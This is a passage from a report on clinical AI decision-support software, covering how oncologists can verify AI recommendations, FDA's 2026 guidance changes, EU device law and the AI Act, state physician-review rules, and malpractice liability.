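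While Mrs. Dunn waits, the oncologist cannot determine what caused the program's recommendation. The oncologist can realistically make four other checks, none of which depends on the program's explanation of its reasoning being correct.

The oncologist checks the input data first, because every later check depends on their accuracy. The oncologist can compare the data with the chart and ask Mrs. Dunn about anything that has changed since the chart was last updated. The next check is for contraindications, which are listed on the drug's label.

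The third check is to read the passage in the guideline itself, because an exact quotation may support only half of the claim. The surrounding text also shows which patients the passage covers and how strong the evidence is. Guidelines contain citation errors too. Jin and colleagues' program examined about 57,000 statements in published guidelines and flagged about 5% as contradicting the sources they cited. Reviewers confirmed 32 of a sample of 100 flagged statements, which suggests a true rate of around 1.5%. That rate is low enough for a doctor to rely on the passage in most consultations.

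Finally, the oncologist can check whether the patients in the cited study resemble Mrs. Dunn. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends asking "Were patients like mine studied?" before trusting an AI tool, and the same question applies to a study the tool cites. An abstract often gives the participants' cancer stage and earlier treatment, which was all Kang needed to see that the taxane study did not fit. Kidney function and other illnesses may appear only in the full paper. If the study excluded people with weak kidneys, it is poor evidence for treating Mrs. Dunn, and her oncologist should give the recommendation no more weight than an unsupported opinion from whoever trained the software.

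## Regulation and responsibility for errors

An oncologist can check the guideline and studies behind a recommendation only if the software shows them. In the United States, what the software shows can also determine whether the developer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it.

### The four American criteria

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

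1. It does not analyze medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

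Software that looks for tumors in mammograms fails the first criterion, however accurate it is. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling users which professionals and patients the product is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is unknown about the patient. For example, if a program recommended cisplatin for Mrs. Dunn without her kidney results, the screen should show that they were missing. The doctor also needs time to use this information, so FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device. One of its examples, a program that warns of sepsis, seems to describe Epic's model.

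Lawyers and researchers disagree about what "basis" means for a language model. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that these models fail the fourth criterion because the real basis of their output is a calculation that no clinician can usefully inspect, and because their citations may not support their claims. The first point would be decisive if "basis" meant the cause of a recommendation, but much of what FDA asks for is supporting evidence, which a doctor can review without knowing what happened inside the model. FDA's examples leave the meaning of "basis" unclear, because FDA classes one program as a device partly on the grounds that users cannot see which variables influenced the recommendations, and those variables are causes.

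The guidance is not binding, and companies usually decide for themselves whether a product qualifies. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes NarxCare, a proprietary program that scores patients' risk from opioids and has bypassed FDA review. Clinicians may be unable to check the basis for a score, and some patients have reportedly lost access to pain treatment because of their scores.

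### What FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. The table draws on the comparison in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
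| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | FDA will not enforce the rules for some, such as a long-term heart risk score |
| Automation bias and urgent decisions | Discussed under criterion 3 | Discussed mainly under criterion 4 |
| Description of the algorithm | Detailed | A summary at a level that suits the user |

Software that recommends one specific antibiotic, for instance, can now reach doctors without FDA review if no other choice is appropriate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as non-device, but legally it is still a device, which FDA has chosen not to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency can reverse that choice if it sees a need.

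Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the old rule seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate. A good argument for the change is that adding an inferior drug to the list would not make the doctor's review any more independent. But Covington also notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to make a judgment that doctors often dispute. Where the Bangkok panel accepted two treatments for the same patient, a program that showed only one would have hidden an acceptable alternative.

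FDA warns that automation bias can lead doctors to follow bad advice from software or to miss something because the software didn't prompt them. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations, when doctors have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency's only citation is an aeronautics paper from 2004. That paper is weak evidence, but newer experiments with doctors support the general claim. They also suggest that FDA worries too little about decisions that aren't urgent, since the radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings were not handling emergencies.

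FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Other supporters, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had complained that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress never wrote into the law. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also note that it did not ask for public comment first. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that many generative AI tools could reach clinics without a review that the old policy would probably have required.

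Both camps may be overstating the effect. Covington points out that most of the policy is unchanged and that the FDA still has not explained how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

FDA also withdrew a 2017 document that week, *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*. It had adopted international principles for showing that a program's output is medically meaningful, that it processes data correctly, and that its results are useful in the intended patients. techinhsr's *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered* criticizes the agency for removing the document without an announcement, a comment period or a replacement, only months before asking the public about similar matters. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that FDA gave no reason, but that the document had never changed what companies had to submit.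 The practical loss is therefore probably small, especially since FDA's new guidance links to the international version.

### Would a system like Watson qualify?

IBM had ended Watson for Oncology before FDA wrote either version of the guidance. A company selling a similar system today would face these questions:

| Criterion | Relevant feature | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Nurses type in findings from scan and pathology reports | Passes, unless the software reads the scans or raw genetic data itself |
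| 2. Medical information | The patient's data are ordinary, but the advice reflects one hospital's preferences | Uncertain |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | The software ranks several treatments | Passes |
| 4. Independent review | The attached articles played no part in the ranking | Fails |

Watson for Oncology may fail the second criterion because of its sources. In a presentation for the FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) say that software fails this criterion if nobody can verify that its information comes from "well-understood and accepted sources". Guidelines and peer-reviewed studies qualify, but the opinions of one or two doctors about synthetic cases probably don't. A version of Watson that relied more on NCCN guidelines might pass.

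To illustrate the fourth criterion, FDA describes a program very similar to Watson that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies. The program is exempt if it provides the full study reports, explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows each drug's contraindications. Watson's ranking came from doctors' preferences, so an oncologist could have read every attached article without reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

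Another of FDA's examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA still classes it as a device because the developer does not tell users enough about those cases or the inputs. IBM's customers knew even less about the 635 synthetic cases behind the lung cancer advice.

IBM might have solved this problem by stating on the label who had trained the software and on what cases, though it is unclear whether the FDA would accept that. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe their validation studies but sets no minimum result. The criterion therefore depends more on disclosure than on the quality of the advice, and a developer could perhaps qualify by honestly reporting weak evidence.

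Whether Watson counts as a device also depends on the user. FDA expects the intended professional to have enough time and training to assess the evidence. An oncologist at Jupiter would meet that condition, but a generalist in a rural American clinic, like the doctors at UB Songdo, might not. Even if FDA had classed Watson as a device, IBM might not have had to run a trial, because manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are similar to one already on sale.

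### European device law and the AI Act

European law has no equivalent exemption for software that lets a doctor check the basis for its recommendations. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* cites *Snitem and Philips France*, in which the EU's highest court held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses.

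Software that informs treatment decisions normally falls into Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A system that recommends chemotherapy could plausibly belong in Class III. All three classes require an outside body to assess the product before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the law uses a product's declared purpose to decide whether it informs or drives a decision, although its actual influence depends on how doctors use it. A manufacturer could describe its product as merely informative even if, as at UB Songdo, doctors followed nearly all its advice.

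The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Under Article 14, developers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is close to this report's definition of physician oversight in hospitals, but does not mention time.

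None of this applies yet to AI in medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in medical devices, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as emergency triage software, the date is December 2, 2027.

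The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says Brussels has only gained time. The dates could matter less if lawmakers accept a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 to remove medical devices from the direct reach of the Act's high-risk rules.

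### Rules that require or relax a doctor's review

Several American states require a human decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Arizona passed a law requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, starting in mid-2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

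These laws mostly leave insurers free to approve care automatically, which makes sense because a wrongful refusal is more likely to harm the patient than a wrongful approval. But a doctor's involvement does not by itself guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 claims they refused with the help of a computer system.

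Utah has relaxed physician review instead. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. The exemption for decision support would not cover Doctronic's software, because it deals directly with patients. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA not intervening, and a future commissioner could change that policy.

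Utah has since expanded the program despite the medical board's objections. Bruce reports that four companies (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI) and two health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) were taking part by October 9, 2026. Goodman and Morgan compare the human monitor of such a system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student arrives at the office. The software has to recognize that a case is difficult before any doctor sees it, and they think current AI is much worse at that than at passing medical exams.

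The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, takes the opposite view from Utah. In October 2025 it adopted a statement endorsing a "physician in the loop", under which AI supports a doctor's judgment and the doctor keeps the final say. The statement does not bind governments. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI are responsible for how they respond to it, and that they should be ready to justify following a recommendation and to record their reasons for rejecting one.

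### Who may be liable

An FDA exemption does not prevent a lawsuit. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains an issue whether or not a product needs FDA review. Developers of exempt software also lack a defense available to makers of devices with FDA's full premarket approval, who can defeat many state-law claims under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

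A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the harm. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied these principles to AI advice in *JAMA*. Their reasoning leads to the following results when a patient is harmed:

| Software's advice | Doctor's response | Doctor's likely position |
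|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and not standard care | Follows it | Liable |
| Wrong, but standard care at the time | Follows it | Not liable |
| Right, and standard care | Rejects it | Liable |
| Right, but not yet standard care | Rejects it and gives standard care | Not liable |

A doctor who gave bevacizumab to the bleeding man would be in the first row, and Watson's recommendation would be a poor defense because the drug's label carried a boxed warning. The last row is less certain than it looks. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession did not recommend it for patients that young. Courts rarely override a profession's standard in this way, but they could if an AI system became clearly better than standard care.

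It can be hard to prove that rejecting good advice caused the harm. Suppose a patient had an 80% chance of surviving two years on the recommended drug and a 70% chance on the drug the doctor chose. Of 100 patients given the doctor's choice, 30 would die within two years. The recommended drug would have saved 10 of them, assuming that everyone who survived on the doctor's choice would also have survived on the recommended drug. So the chance that it would have saved any particular one of the 30 is one in three, and American courts usually require more than 50%. Some states allow compensation for the lost chance itself.

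Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice. For a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford searched for American court decisions involving software and physical injury. They found only 51, most of which did not involve AI. A developer can face a claim even when a clinician used the software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), one of the 51 decisions, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against a medical records company whose ordering screen had allegedly contributed to a delay in monitoring a patient after surgery.

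In a 2021 study of potential jurors by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency toward doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

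In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants read short summaries and didn't hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who worries about being sued has more reason to accept AI advice than to question it, which would undermine the review that regulators count on.

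### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver, but here the person protects the system and its makers. Critics of mandatory review fear that doctors will end up in this position.

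Holding the doctor responsible is fair in the case of the man with severe bleeding, because his doctor could see the bleeding, read the label and refuse the drug. The criticism of holding doctors responsible is much stronger when a program recommends cisplatin slightly too often for older patients, because the developer is far better placed than any one doctor to detect that pattern. When a clinician approves renewals from a crowded queue, the employer who sets the pace has more control over the quality of the review than the clinician does.

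Freeing doctors from liability altogether would remove one of their reasons to check the software's recommendations, but American law may place too much liability on them. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug or device maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If courts extend this doctrine to software, a developer could defend itself with the same disclosures that qualified its software for an FDA exemption, arguing that the doctor had all the information needed to catch the mistake. FDA's criteria cover the information the developer provides, but not whether hospitals give doctors enough time to read it.

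The EU is moving more of the risk to developers. A new product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and can ease a patient's burden of proof when the technology is very complex. If defective software harms a patient, the developer's liability to that patient is not reduced because a doctor's mistake also contributed. The patient still has to establish a defect, and a treatment recommendation that proves wrong for one person does not necessarily mean the software is defective.

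The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures, since they are best placed to manage the risk. This is reasonable for a system that acts alone, but it leaves open how to divide responsibility when a doctor reviews the advice. A court could start by asking who was able to prevent the mistake. To answer, it would need a record of what data the software received, what it displayed, and how long the doctor had to respond.
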